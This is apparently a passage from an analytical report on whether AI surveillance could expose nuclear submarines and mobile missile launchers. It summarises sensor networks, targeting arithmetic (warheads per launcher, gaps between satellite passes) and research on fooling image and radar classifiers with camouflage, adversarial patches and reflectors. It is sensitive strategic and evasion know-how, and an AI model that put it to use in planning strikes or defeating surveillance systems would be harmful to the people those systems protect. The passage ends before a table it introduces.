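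Some parts of the system exist. Zhejiang University connected seabed instruments to the shore in 2014, and in August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data live during a submarine-hunting exercise near Vladivostok. Graham and Singer think the idea has moved quickly from the laboratory to the sea. Horowitz is more cautious and describes the system as still in research and prototyping. He thinks an AI-enabled transparent ocean is unlikely because communicating underwater is difficult, though he does not rule out a breakthrough. Neither source gives evidence that the five layers work together or that they have found a foreign submarine that was trying to hide.

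China is also buying conventional equipment for hunting submarines. Erickson counts seven new ocean surveillance ships built since 2017 to listen for submarines. CSIS's *Building Undersea Power* mentions a submarine-hunting aerial drone, the Wing Loong X, which China unveiled at the 2025 Dubai Airshow. Erickson judges that China is developing layered detection inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Beyond the chain, China has fewer sensors, few patrol aircraft and limited logistics, and its ability to hunt submarines is much weaker.

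Coy gives the range of the American Trident missile as about 12,000 kilometres, so American missile submarines can strike Beijing from most of the Pacific and Indian Oceans without entering the waters where China is installing sensors. The submarines most at risk from China's Transparent Ocean network are American attack submarines, including any sent to hunt Chinese missile submarines in their bastions. In its present form, the network would do more to protect China's second-strike force than to threaten America's.

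### Atlantic Net and the American delays

Britain announced its own network, Atlantic Net, on 10 November 2026. The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) says that drones, sensors and AI systems will give warships and attack submarines earlier warning of Russian submarines. Ocean Infinity, a private company, will help run the network, which is the first phase of a larger programme, Atlantic Bastion. The programme is unrelated to the "bastion" strategy of hiding missile submarines near home.

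According to Forces News' *Atlantic Net*, the network will monitor the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, as SOSUS did in the Cold War. The navy expects it to have a minimum capability in September 2027 and to cover three times the area by February 2028. Like SOSUS, the network only has to alert crewed ships and aircraft, which then track the submarine.

Russia now probably keeps its missile submarines farther north, so most of the boats that cross this line should be attack submarines and other vessels heading for the Atlantic. Some might be looking for the one missile submarine that Britain keeps at sea. The ministry lists protecting Britain's nuclear deterrent among the network's purposes, and that seems a more realistic use than threatening Russia's deterrent. Britain has not published a detection range or a false-alarm rate, and the system is not yet in service.

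American drone programmes have gone more slowly. O'Connor cites a July report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found the Orca about five years late. The Pentagon's research agency does not expect its Manta Ray drone to be operational for another decade. In March the company Anduril announced that the Pentagon had chosen it to build a different large drone. Bruce Jones of Brookings describes the American record as "stop/start/re-start/stop". He also cautions that nobody outside China can tell whether the drones it has paraded are operational or "a form of misdirection".

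These delays came partly from American management and partly from physics, so they are weak evidence about what another country could build. But they suggest how long it can take to turn a design into a reliable underwater vehicle, which is the stage that faster AI research would shorten least.

### The claim of a 5 per cent chance of escape

In August 2025 the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control* published a study of an AI system for hunting submarines. Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, led the study, and Chen's South China Morning Post article, *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, brought it to wider attention. The system combines data from sonobuoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness. It then advises a crew on where to search and how to respond when the submarine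 turns, goes quiet or releases a decoy.

The figure of about 95 per cent comes from computer simulations, and accounts differ on what it measures. According to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), it is the share of simulations in which the system located its target. Chen writes of submarines escaping "detection and attack", while Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* calls it a success rate in identifying targets. Locating, identifying and attacking a submarine are separate steps, and a system could do well at one and badly at another.

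A simulation like this can help a helicopter crew compare search plans. It cannot show how far away the buoys would detect a real submarine, because the programmers decide how loud the target is and how sound travels. They also decide how the submarine's captain behaves. Army Recognition says the researchers trained the system to recognise evasive manoeuvres and decoys, but a real captain might try something that was not in the training.

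None of the three press accounts describes a trial at sea against a submarine or gives the false-alarm rate, the number of helicopters or the size of the initial search area. The search area is especially important because search time grows in proportion to it. Under the formula for random searches of a moving target, a team of helicopters that can sweep 1,000 square kilometres an hour would need about 15 hours to reach a 95 per cent chance of success in an area of 5,000 square kilometres. It would need more than a year in a bastion of three million square kilometres. A 95 per cent success rate would therefore be unsurprising if the simulated search started from a recent sighting.

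Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful by evaluating data from many sensors, but that expecting a fully integrated system currently seems optimistic. The evidence supports his caution more than it supports the headline. Even if the 5 per cent figure were right, China would still have to get its helicopters within reach of the submarines, and American missile submarines can patrol thousands of kilometres from the nearest Chinese base.

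## Whether satellites and image recognition can track mobile missiles

Mobile launchers hide on land, where cameras and radar work much better than at sea. A satellite can photograph a launcher parked in the open clearly enough for an analyst to recognise it. But launchers spend most of their time under cover, and one that has been photographed may move many kilometres before the next satellite passes.

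### How launchers hide

Most launchers spend peacetime in garrisons, which are hard to conceal. Researchers at CSIS used satellite images to study an undeclared North Korean base at Sinpung-dong. They think that the base houses six to nine long-range missiles with their launchers and that the country has roughly 15 to 20 undeclared missile bases and support sites.

Once outside the garrison, launchers stay under cover or keep moving. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examined how China might do this with its DF-31 missile. Li Bin, an arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University, estimated from photographs that the launcher is 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and weighs about 56 tonnes when loaded. Those figures are close to the upper limits for ordinary lorries on Chinese roads. Li suspects that China accepted a shorter range and a smaller warhead so that the missile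 would not need special roads.

A missile crew could keep driving throughout a crisis, so that an attacker would have to cover a wide area with warheads. Alternatively, it could occasionally move its launcher to a new hiding place in peacetime, under cloud and without the warhead. Li prefers occasional moves because the launcher then risks detection only while it is on the road. However, the launcher would have to leave its hiding place to fire. In one Chinese exercise that Li cites, the crew took 27 minutes to prepare and launch.

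### What the sensors can detect

An attacker has to use radar instead of cameras at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture from echoes collected as the satellite moves, and works best on things that stay still. Moving-target radar filters out the ground and leaves only moving vehicles by using the Doppler effect, the slight change in a radio wave's frequency when it bounces off something approaching or receding.

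Moving-target radar is difficult to operate from orbit because the satellite's own motion changes the frequency of the radar echo far more than the launcher's motion does. A satellite travels at nearly 7 kilometres a second, more than a thousand times faster than a launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour. But Fetter and Sankaran report that RADARSAT-2, a Canadian civilian satellite, has detected cars travelling at 8 kilometres an hour.

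Moving-target radar cannot detect a launcher that has stopped, or one that is crossing the radar beam at nearly a right angle and so is barely approaching or receding. Li assumed that a future American radar would detect anything approaching or receding at more than 2.4 kilometres an hour. A launcher travelling at 20 kilometres an hour would escape that radar if it were moving within about 7 degrees of perpendicular to the beam.

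Buildings, hills and trees block radar too. Li calculated that a three-storey building three metres from a launcher would hide it from any satellite on that side less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar Li studied also could not look straight down, which left it less than a one in four chance of detecting the launcher. On a road lined with leafy trees, it had almost no chance. Li based these odds on 21 satellites. With hundreds in orbit, one would more often be high in the sky or on the exposed side of the road.

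Aircraft can watch one area continuously, but they are vulnerable to air defences and cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime. Satellites that intercept radio signals can locate a transmitter, as American intelligence did with Soviet convoys, but only when the crew transmits. Hidden ground sensors can monitor a road junction for months if someone can place them there.

### Where machine learning helps

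The most straightforward use of machine learning is to sort through more images than people could look at. Its usefulness depends heavily on the area searched. China covers about ten million square kilometres, so a program that wrongly flags one spot in every 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false alarms each time it searched the country. By Li's figures, China had 1.68 million kilometres of standard roads. Searching only a strip 100 metres wide along those roads would cover 168,000 square kilometres and produce about 170 false alarms, but it would miss every launcher that had left the road.

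Recognising the vehicle is harder than detecting it. A launcher of the size Li estimated covers about five pixels in a radar image with 3-metre pixels, 45 with 1-metre pixels and 720 with 25-centimetre pixels. Five pixels are enough to detect an object the size of a lorry, but not to tell a launcher from the many lorries of that size. The sharpest images cover much less ground, so operators usually have to know where to look before taking one. A launcher's radar image also changes with the angle of view, and the software has to recognise it from every angle.

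Software could also learn a crew's habits. For example, ten launchers might have 20 hiding places each, and software might find from months of observation that each launcher spends 80 per cent of its time in just four of them. The attacker could then aim at four sites per launcher instead of 20 and have an 80 per cent chance of hitting any particular launcher. But if the crews choose their sites independently, the chance that all ten launchers are at their usual sites is only 11 per cent. Crews could remove the pattern by choosing sites at random.

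The fourth use is cueing, in which one sensor's report is used to aim another for a closer look. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Paul Bracken (2020) expects this to matter more than any single sensor. He describes a "high touch" system that checks each target repeatedly, combining satellites and drones with security cameras, tracked mobile phones, hacked computers and informers. AI would direct the sensors and find targets in the data they collect.

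Phones and cameras could reveal a convoy that satellites had missed, and they do not depend on the weather. But the country being watched controls the cameras and can take away its soldiers' phones. Bracken's argument also depends on combining sources that are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot check how well they work together. The whole process also has to finish before the launcher moves again.

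### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just after a satellite passes could be up to 16 kilometres away after 24 minutes, anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres. After 3 minutes it could be up to 2 kilometres away, in a circle of about 13 square kilometres. Halving the time between satellite passes cuts the search area to a quarter, because the area grows with the square of the time.

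The search area shrinks further if launchers stay on roads. The table compares a launcher that can use a network with 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, Li's average for China, with one that has only a single straight road.

| Time since the last look | Farthest distance | Area | Road to search, average network | Road to search, one straight road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 804 km² | 137 km | 32 km |
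| 12 minutes | 8 km | 201 km² | 34 km | 16 km |
| 6 minutes | 4 km | 50 km² | 9 km | 8 km |
| 3 minutes | 2 km | 13 km² | about 4 km | 4 km |

If a launcher is confined to a network of roads, halving the interval between images still reduces the amount of road to search to about a quarter. On a single road, the reduction is only half, but there is much less road to search. If the launcher can drive across open country, the search must also cover the land off the roads.

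The launcher also keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. Li assumed a 14-minute flight from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. He also used an American planning figure that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, so one warhead covers nearly 6 kilometres of road. If the attacker knew exactly where the launcher was when it fired, it would need about eight warheads to cover every road the launcher could reach. If it had last located the launcher 3 minutes before firing, it would need about 12, and if 24 minutes before, about 60.

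Better satellites could therefore cut the number of warheads to a fifth, but more frequent passes alone would never bring it below eight. To use fewer than eight, the attacker would have to use faster missiles, fire from closer or redirect the warheads in flight.

Li expected China to have about 20 such launchers and concluded that mobility alone would not protect them. Even in a dense road network, where destroying each launcher might take 16 warheads, the United States could spare the 320 needed to destroy them all. The launchers' survival depended on the attacker not knowing where they were.

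### Lieber and Press's model of North Korea

Lieber and Press (2017) tested their argument about concealment on North Korea, a small country with a small arsenal. They made a digital map of its roads and calculated what share of the roads radar could observe from different positions, allowing for the mountains.

They assumed that a military radar satellite can detect moving, truck-sized vehicles in a strip 150 kilometres wide, because a civilian one could already do so. A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of North Korea could observe 90 per cent of the country's roads on average, and would make about two and a half such passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their military radar satellites, about twenty in all, North Korean missile crews might have as little as 24 minutes between passes.

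Next they added drones, which can stay in place.

| Drones | Share of North Korea's roads covered |
|---|---|
| Four patrolling 80 km outside the country | 54% |
| Four stealth drones inside the country | 84% |
| Both together | 97% |

The drones outside the country continuously watch the 54 per cent of roads they cover. The stealth drones inspect a road only after another sensor reports something, and their 84 per cent is the share of roads that a drone could reach and inspect within five minutes of such a report. In five minutes, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would move about 3 kilometres. On the 43 per cent of roads that only the stealth drones cover, the attacker would depend on satellites or ground sensors to detect the launcher first. The satellites would leave gaps there, and the model does not include an estimate of how often a launcher would pass through them undetected.

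Lieber and Press acknowledge most of these limits. They also assume that the stealth drones survive over hostile territory, though they expect flying low to help.

North Korea has since become a harder target. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), it has more than 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. If an attacker could not cover 3 per cent of the roads and missed the same share of launchers, it would miss six out of 200. Most of these missiles probably carry conventional warheads, but an attacker that cannot tell which are nuclear has to find them all.

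Lieber and Press expected North Korea to adapt, but argued that its countermeasures would have drawbacks and limits. Launchers that avoid coastal roads are crowded into a smaller area inland. Crews that stop using their radios are harder to find, but also harder for their commanders to reach. A country that blinds radar satellites still has to deal with drones and ground sensors. These problems are a good reason to doubt that one countermeasure would be enough, but they do not show that an attacker could find every launcher.

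### MacDonald's study of tracking

*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, is a more detailed public study of satellite tracking. MacDonald designed a set of constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations to see how often they would detect a launcher. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position would grow between detections, and calculated how many warheads the attacker would need to cover everywhere the launcher might be. He applied this method to attacks on an equal opponent and on a weaker one.

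MacDonald found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that countries could defeat such a system with countermeasures that are cheap or that they already have. He therefore thinks satellites are unlikely to undermine the survivability of mobile missiles.

In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other researchers had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. He said mobile missiles can easily survive today if crews make simple changes in how they operate. An unsigned research proposal, the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), explains how this could work. Crews can predict when satellites will pass, so they can drive only in the gaps between passes and hide the rest of the time.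 An attacker that loses track of a launcher this way can't find it again for as long as it can hide.

In the North Korea model, the gap between satellite passes is 24 minutes. A launcher that uses ten gaps in a row could travel up to 160 kilometres in four hours without any satellite detecting it. The attacker would then have to search about 80,000 square kilometres, the same area as if no satellite had passed in that time. In practice the launcher would cover less ground, because it has to reach shelter before each pass.

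The launcher also needs a shelter it can reach before each satellite pass. With 24 minutes between passes, shelters could be up to 16 kilometres apart, and a country could probably find or build enough of them. With 3 minutes between passes, the launcher would need a shelter every 2 kilometres, which would be very hard to arrange along a whole route. A pass every 3 minutes over North Korea would take about 190 evenly spaced satellites, assuming Lieber and Press's rate of two and a half useful passes per satellite per day.

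Driving between satellite passes therefore works well against today's satellites but poorly against a much larger constellation. Against a constellation that size, MacDonald's argument depends on jammers and decoys. Crews also have to know about every satellite that might be watching, including commercial ones, and they cannot predict when a stealth drone will arrive. The Stanton proposal describes its findings as tentative, but it fairly criticizes the North Korea model for measuring how much road is visible rather than how long an attacker could track a whole force.

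### What changes for Russia and China

Lieber and Press did not apply their result directly to Russia or China, partly because both are much larger than North Korea. They calculated that a satellite could scan up to twelve squares, each 150 kilometres across, in one pass. Together these cover 270,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of North Korea but under 3 per cent of China. To cover China as densely as the four stealth drones cover North Korea, the attacker would need more than 300 on patrol at any time, all inside some of the world's best air defences. Drones outside the border could not observe roads deep in the interior.

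But an attacker could search a manageable area rather than the whole country if a satellite passed soon after the launchers left their garrison. A 150-kilometre strip centred on the garrison includes the roads within about two hours' drive. The search becomes much harder once the launchers have had a night to disperse.

China also has far more launchers than Li expected. It has about 130, not counting the roughly 300 that carry intermediate-range missiles. An attacker that knew every launcher's current position would need eight warheads for each, or about 1,040 in total. It would need about 1,560 if its information were 3 minutes old, and about 7,800 if it were 24 minutes old. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads and would need some of them for China's silos. These totals assume that every launcher is moving, which favours China. An attacker might need only one or two warheads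 for a launcher it finds parked.

### Radar satellites in orbit

The United States has been trying to build a satellite constellation for tracking vehicles since the 1990s. Li describes Discoverer II, a programme that began in 1998 with plans for 24 satellites at about $100 million each. Its planners expected a full system to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years. Congress ended the programme in 2000 because of doubts about its cost and schedule.

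Later estimates were far higher. Fetter and Sankaran report that in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 21-satellite system would cost $66 billion to $95 billion, including 20 years of operation. Even that system could have imaged a given place at 1-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites.

Small commercial radar satellites could scan as much area as the 21 large ones and cost less to build. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18, with a resolution of up to 25 centimetres, and at least four other companies planned constellations. Matching the area scanned by the large satellites would take about 2,100 of ICEYE's. At ICEYE's prices, these would cost roughly $10 billion to $21 billion before launch, compared with $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build the large ones. This comparison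 considers only the area scanned, and the smaller satellites' weaker radars may have more trouble picking out a slow vehicle from far away.

A determined government could build a constellation of that size. China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of a drive to use them for surveillance and targeting, though not all of them carry radar. MacDonald's cost estimate is therefore the part of his argument most likely to go out of date, especially if AI makes satellites cheaper to design, as Pimpale expects. MacDonald's findings about countermeasures should last longer.

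A large constellation would also produce an enormous amount of data, which the satellites would have to send to the ground or process on board. If onboard software could pick out likely launchers, the satellites would need to transmit only a small part of the data. This may be one of machine learning's most useful contributions, because it would shorten the time between the radar pulse and the warning.

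### The hunts for Scuds and Iranian launchers

Sceptics still favour the example of 1991, when the coalition failed to confirm the destruction of a single mobile Scud launcher. In a Belfer Center policy brief, Lieber and Press accept that the coalition had "enormous difficulty", but say that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors and can send their data to commanders much faster. The wars with Iran have partly tested this claim.

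Israel hunted Iran's launchers during the twelve-day war of June 2025 and said it had put about half of them out of action. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In March, Israel said it had put about 60 per cent of an estimated 470 launchers out of action, destroying about 200 and making another 80 unusable with air strikes on the entrances of the tunnels where Iran kept them. If Israel's figures for both wars are right, Iran replaced or repaired most of its earlier losses within about eight months.

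American estimates were less favourable to the attackers. Kogan (2026), in *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*, relayed a CNN report from early April that US intelligence thought about half of the launchers had survived five weeks of strikes. The CNN report, as carried by the local broadcaster KQ2, adds that this total may include launchers that the strikes had buried but not destroyed. Much of the gap between the two countries' figures could therefore come from how they count intact launchers stuck underground.

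In April, Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reported that Iran could repair or dig out many of the launchers it had lost. By May, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, American assessments found that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers in the field and had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, rejected the idea that the force was largely intact. It estimated that Iran had lost about half of its launchers and said that the strikes had reduced Iran's rate of fire.

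Estimates of the missiles themselves vary just as much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran was thought to have had about 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war. In November, i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) gave a current figure of 1,500 to 2,500. If that was half the pre-war arsenal, Iran had started with 3,000 to 5,000. American officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* said the exact number was difficult to track. An attacker planning a disarming strike would have the same problem, because it cannot be sure it has found every weapon without knowing how many exist.

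The attackers did far better in 2026 than in 1991. Even by the lowest estimate, Iran lost nearly a third of its launchers, at least temporarily. But control of the air probably explains much of the improvement. Aircraft that can fly over a country for weeks can wait near a road or base, attack within minutes of a sighting, and return to close a tunnel that the defender has reopened. They can also trap launchers in a known tunnel without finding each one. The published totals do not separate launchers caught on the move from those hit or buried at known bases, so they are weak evidence of how well image recognition worked.

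### Why nuclear launchers are a different target

A conventional campaign can succeed without destroying every launcher. Slowing Iran's fire saved lives and interceptors, even though at least 190 of the 470 launchers survived by Israel's count. If each surviving launcher had carried a nuclear missile, the campaign would have been a catastrophe for the attackers. The attackers also had more than a month, whereas a disarming strike has to reach every launcher within minutes. Trapping a launcher in a tunnel for two weeks helps in a conventional war, but a nuclear launcher could still retaliate once its crew dug it out.

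Firing also reveals a launcher's position, because satellites can detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Iranian and Iraqi crews kept firing throughout their wars, and each launch gave opposing forces another chance to find them. A nuclear force, however, can stay hidden and silent until it retaliates. Russia and China also have air defences that would make weeks of patrols over their territory impossible, or at least extremely dangerous.

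Other differences favour the attacker. Long and Green, writing about the Scud hunt, pointed out that nuclear warheads do not have to land as close as conventional bombs to destroy a launcher, and that an attacker can map a rival's hiding places in advance. Long-range nuclear missiles also need large vehicles, which may be easier to recognise. The United States might therefore still be able to find a small nuclear force whose garrisons and habits it knew well, even though some Iranian launchers were never found.

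But a nuclear force in a crisis might not follow those habits. Bracken points out that no country has ever deployed all of its mobile missiles to the field at once. An attacker would have trained its software on exercises and partial deployments, and the crews might not know how well they could hide until they tried.

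## Whether decoys and deception can defeat AI surveillance

MacDonald is confident in mobile missiles, and Stefanick in submarines, partly because both expect that a defender can mislead a search for less money than the attacker would need to improve it. Their arguments weaken if AI makes searches much harder to mislead. But if AI is itself easy to fool, adding sensors may help the attacker less than it expects.

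### Ways to mislead a search

A decoy imitates a weapon and gives the attacker too many targets. A simple decoy only has to look right in a photograph, while a better one also reflects radar and gives off heat. Concealment uses methods such as netting, radar-absorbing materials or very short radio messages to reduce what sensors pick up.

Disguising a launcher as an ordinary lorry turns civilian traffic into free decoys. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a program that misidentified only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles as launchers could produce about 100 false targets for each real one. That implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, which is plausible in a country as large as China. They also expect generative AI to produce fake radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic, and think a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

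Jamming interferes with the radar signal. A noise jammer drowns out a radar's echoes, and a deceptive jammer sends back false ones. But if the radar fails over only one valley, the attacker knows where to look next, so the defender has to jam empty valleys too.

A defender can also attack the satellites and the networks that connect them. Shooting down a few satellites would do little against a constellation of hundreds, but hacking might disable many sensors at once. In 2007 Israel reportedly cut the link between Syria's air-defence radars and their operators' screens before it bombed a Syrian nuclear reactor. Fetter and Sankaran suspect that such attacks work best the first time, against an opponent that does not expect them.

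The last method is to corrupt the examples a program learns from. A defender could hack into the attacker's collection and add false examples, but it may not need to. If its crews save some of their camouflage for wartime, the attacker can label every peacetime picture correctly and still train a program that fails in a war.

### Why classifiers are easy to fool

Researchers have few examples to work with. Public studies of radar recognition still rely heavily on MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images whose standard test covers ten types of ground vehicle. Intelligence agencies certainly have more examples, but none come from a nuclear war.

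A program can also fail when conditions change slightly. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to find a single missile viewed at a slant. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. The false confidence may be worse than the errors, because a commander who knew the program was failing could ignore it. A classifier's score measures how well an object fits the categories the classifier has learned, so an unfamiliar object can score highly in the wrong category.

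*SRAW-Attack* (2026) finds that radar classifiers can rely too heavily on the background of an image rather than on the vehicle. Such a classifier may do well in tests with familiar backgrounds but fail when the vehicle moves somewhere new.

Someone trying to fool these programs can exploit the way they learn. Training improves a program's accuracy by adjusting its weights, and a person can use a similar process to adjust an image, with the weights fixed, so that the program scores it less accurately. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the changes can be too small for a person to notice. An image that fools one program often fools others, so a country hiding its forces could practise on its own program without obtaining its adversary's software.

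### How far recognition falls

Recent experiments have measured the effect of several kinds of deception. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise military vehicles in photographs, then tested it on vehicles covered with branches, netting or camouflage sheets. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added patterns on or around cars to hide them from a program that searches overhead photographs.

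Two other teams worked with radar. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) either altered an image's pixels or added false reflections to it. In *ARMOR* (2026), Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on altered images to teach them to resist such changes.

The scores in the table are percentages. The two photographic tests measure how well a program locates and names vehicles, while the radar tests measure only naming, so scores are comparable only within a row.

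| Test | No deception | Deception, no defence | Deception, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged vehicles in photographs (Stein and colleagues) | 87 | 57 | 70 |
| Patterns added to overhead photographs (Woo and Lee) | 56 | 6–11 | not tested |
| Vehicles on radar, altered pixels (Brignac and colleagues) | 90 | 0 | 94 |
| Vehicles on radar, false reflections (Brignac and colleagues) | 90 | 31 | 86 |
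| Vehicles on radar, altered pixels (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | 92–98 | not given | 75–84 |
| Ships on radar, altered pixels (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | 45–55 | not given | 39–42 |

The most dramatic failures are the least realistic because they require altering individual pixels. A missile crew would need access to the attacker's image files to do that, but in practice it can change only the scene that the satellite observes. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated a physical version, in which reflectors on and around a vehicle change its radar image. Carefully chosen positions fooled a known classifier in 69 per cent of views, compared with 7 per cent for random positions. But the arrangement becomes less effective if the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors, and Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack against a real radar.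 In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) try to make such attacks more physically feasible with a method closer to electronic jamming.

Overhead photographs show a similar gap between computer tests and real scenes. Even random patterns cut the score in Woo and Lee's computer test from 56 to between 20 and 40 per cent, so part of the effect came from just covering or surrounding the car. Citing an earlier study, they also give results for printed patterns and real cars photographed from 40 to 60 metres up. The program's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level, depending on the light, the place and the position of the pattern. The program was old, and the patterns' designers had full knowledge of it. A satellite hundreds of kilometres up would also record far less of a pattern's detail.

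Ordinary camouflage is better evidence because armies already use it. Stein and colleagues' program scored 30 points lower on camouflaged vehicles, even though most of them were close to the camera and clearly visible. It usually still found the vehicle but often failed to identify its type. An attacker has to make the same kind of distinction to tell a launcher from a lorry.

Detection programs can be trained to recover some of the performance they lose to camouflage. Stein and colleagues used generative AI to paint camouflage onto ordinary training photographs, which recovered 13 of the 30 lost points. Drawing black bars across the vehicles recovered about 6, so much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The image generator imitated the special camouflage sheets poorly until the researchers gave it 14 real examples. The detection program's score on those sheets then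 rose from 75 to as much as 80. An attacker may therefore need only a few photographs of a new camouflage to start adapting to it.

Brignac and colleagues' defence generates ten new radar views of the object from other angles, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. False details rarely persist when the angle changes, but Brignac and colleagues did not test the defence against an opponent who knew about it and planned around it. That is a serious gap, because Fetter and Sankaran report that in 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences by designing an attack for each. None of these experiments involved submarines.

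### Geist's argument that AI favours the hider

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the defence policy specialist Edward Geist makes the fullest case that AI strengthens deception at least as much as detection. He criticises, among others, the American officers who, after the 1991 Gulf War, expected computers to "lift the fog of war". In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface.

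*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons for doubting this. One is that faulty sensors or enemy deception may make the data wrong. An analyst then needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and more reports of the same uncertain quality cannot provide one.

The other reason comes from computer science. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same set of sensor reports. Extra reports rule some of them out, but the work of finding the right one can grow faster than computing power. For example, there are more than two quintillion ways to match 20 vehicles in one image to 20 in the next. Efficient methods exist for matching two images, but nobody knows a method for three or more guaranteed to be fast in every case.

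Lin admires the book but points out limits to this second argument. It applies to the worst case, and the problems on real battlefields may be much easier to solve. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and usually takes far less computing. These replies are strong when nobody is trying to make the problem hard, but a defender with many decoys is deliberately pushing the attacker towards the hard cases, and a disarming strike leaves little room for approximation.

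Geist also argues that AI would be most useful to the defender. A defender knows its own launchers and submarines, and can use AI to simulate attacks on them and test countermeasures. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. In a review, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's imagined "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. According to Perry World House, Geist thinks such machines could allow nuclear deterrence to hold. Simon Ings of New Scientist, quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, concludes from the book that fakery is "so cheap and effective" that it will favour those who want to confuse.

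Geist's best argument is about who knows more, but the advantage is not entirely on one side. The defender does not know the attacker's sensors or software, so it cannot be sure that a countermeasure that works in its own simulator will work against them. Lemeire and colleagues found that reflectors arranged to fool one classifier were often less effective against others.

### The case that AI will see through deception

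An attacker with several kinds of sensor is harder to deceive. A painted canvas launcher may look real in a photograph, but it reflects little radar and has no warm engine. A radio decoy with no vehicle beside it fails as soon as a satellite photographs the spot. Each extra sensor forces the defender to build a more complete imitation, which costs more and takes longer to make.

Using several radar receivers also helps detect false echoes. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) explains that a real object appears at a different distance from each receiver, while a false echo may appear at the same distance from all of them. It says this gives multi-receiver systems "an inherent advantage" in detecting deception. A large constellation of radar satellites could use this method if its satellites worked together closely enough.

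Decoys also have to behave realistically. A real launcher travels with guards and supply vehicles, and returns to its garrison for repairs. A decoy that sits in the same clearing for six months may stand out, especially to software that compares thousands of images. The defender can make real launchers behave like decoys, for instance by leaving them parked under the same nets for weeks, but they then lose some of the protection they get from moving.

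These arguments are strongest in peacetime, when the attacker has years to collect examples and correct mistakes, and weaker for countermeasures that appear only in a crisis. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up by accident as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Patriot needed eleven software changes before it worked against the missiles. An attacker attempting a disarming strike would not have time to make any such changes.

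### What nine decoys are worth

Suppose a country has 100 launchers in the field and nine decoys for each. The attacker has located all 1,000 objects and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying each one. If it recognises a share r of the decoys, it must strike 1 + 9(1 − r) targets for every launcher. The table assumes that the attacker never mistakes a real launcher for a decoy.

| Share of decoys recognised | Targets per launcher | Total targets | Warheads needed |
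|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 550 | 1,100 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 280 | 560 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 190 | 380 |
| 99% | 1.09 | 109 | 218 |

An attacker that recognises none of the decoys needs more warheads than the United States has deployed, while one that recognises 90 per cent of them needs only about a fifth of the US deployed total. Better recognition can therefore remove most of the protection that decoys provide, and the defender would need ten times as many decoys to restore it.

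However, assuming that the attacker never dismisses a real launcher is very generous to the attacker, because making a program reject more decoys also makes it reject more launchers. A good program might score a launcher higher than a decoy about 98 per cent of the time when shown one of each. If its scores for launchers and decoys follow two bell curves of equal width, and its errors are independent, the trade-off is as follows.

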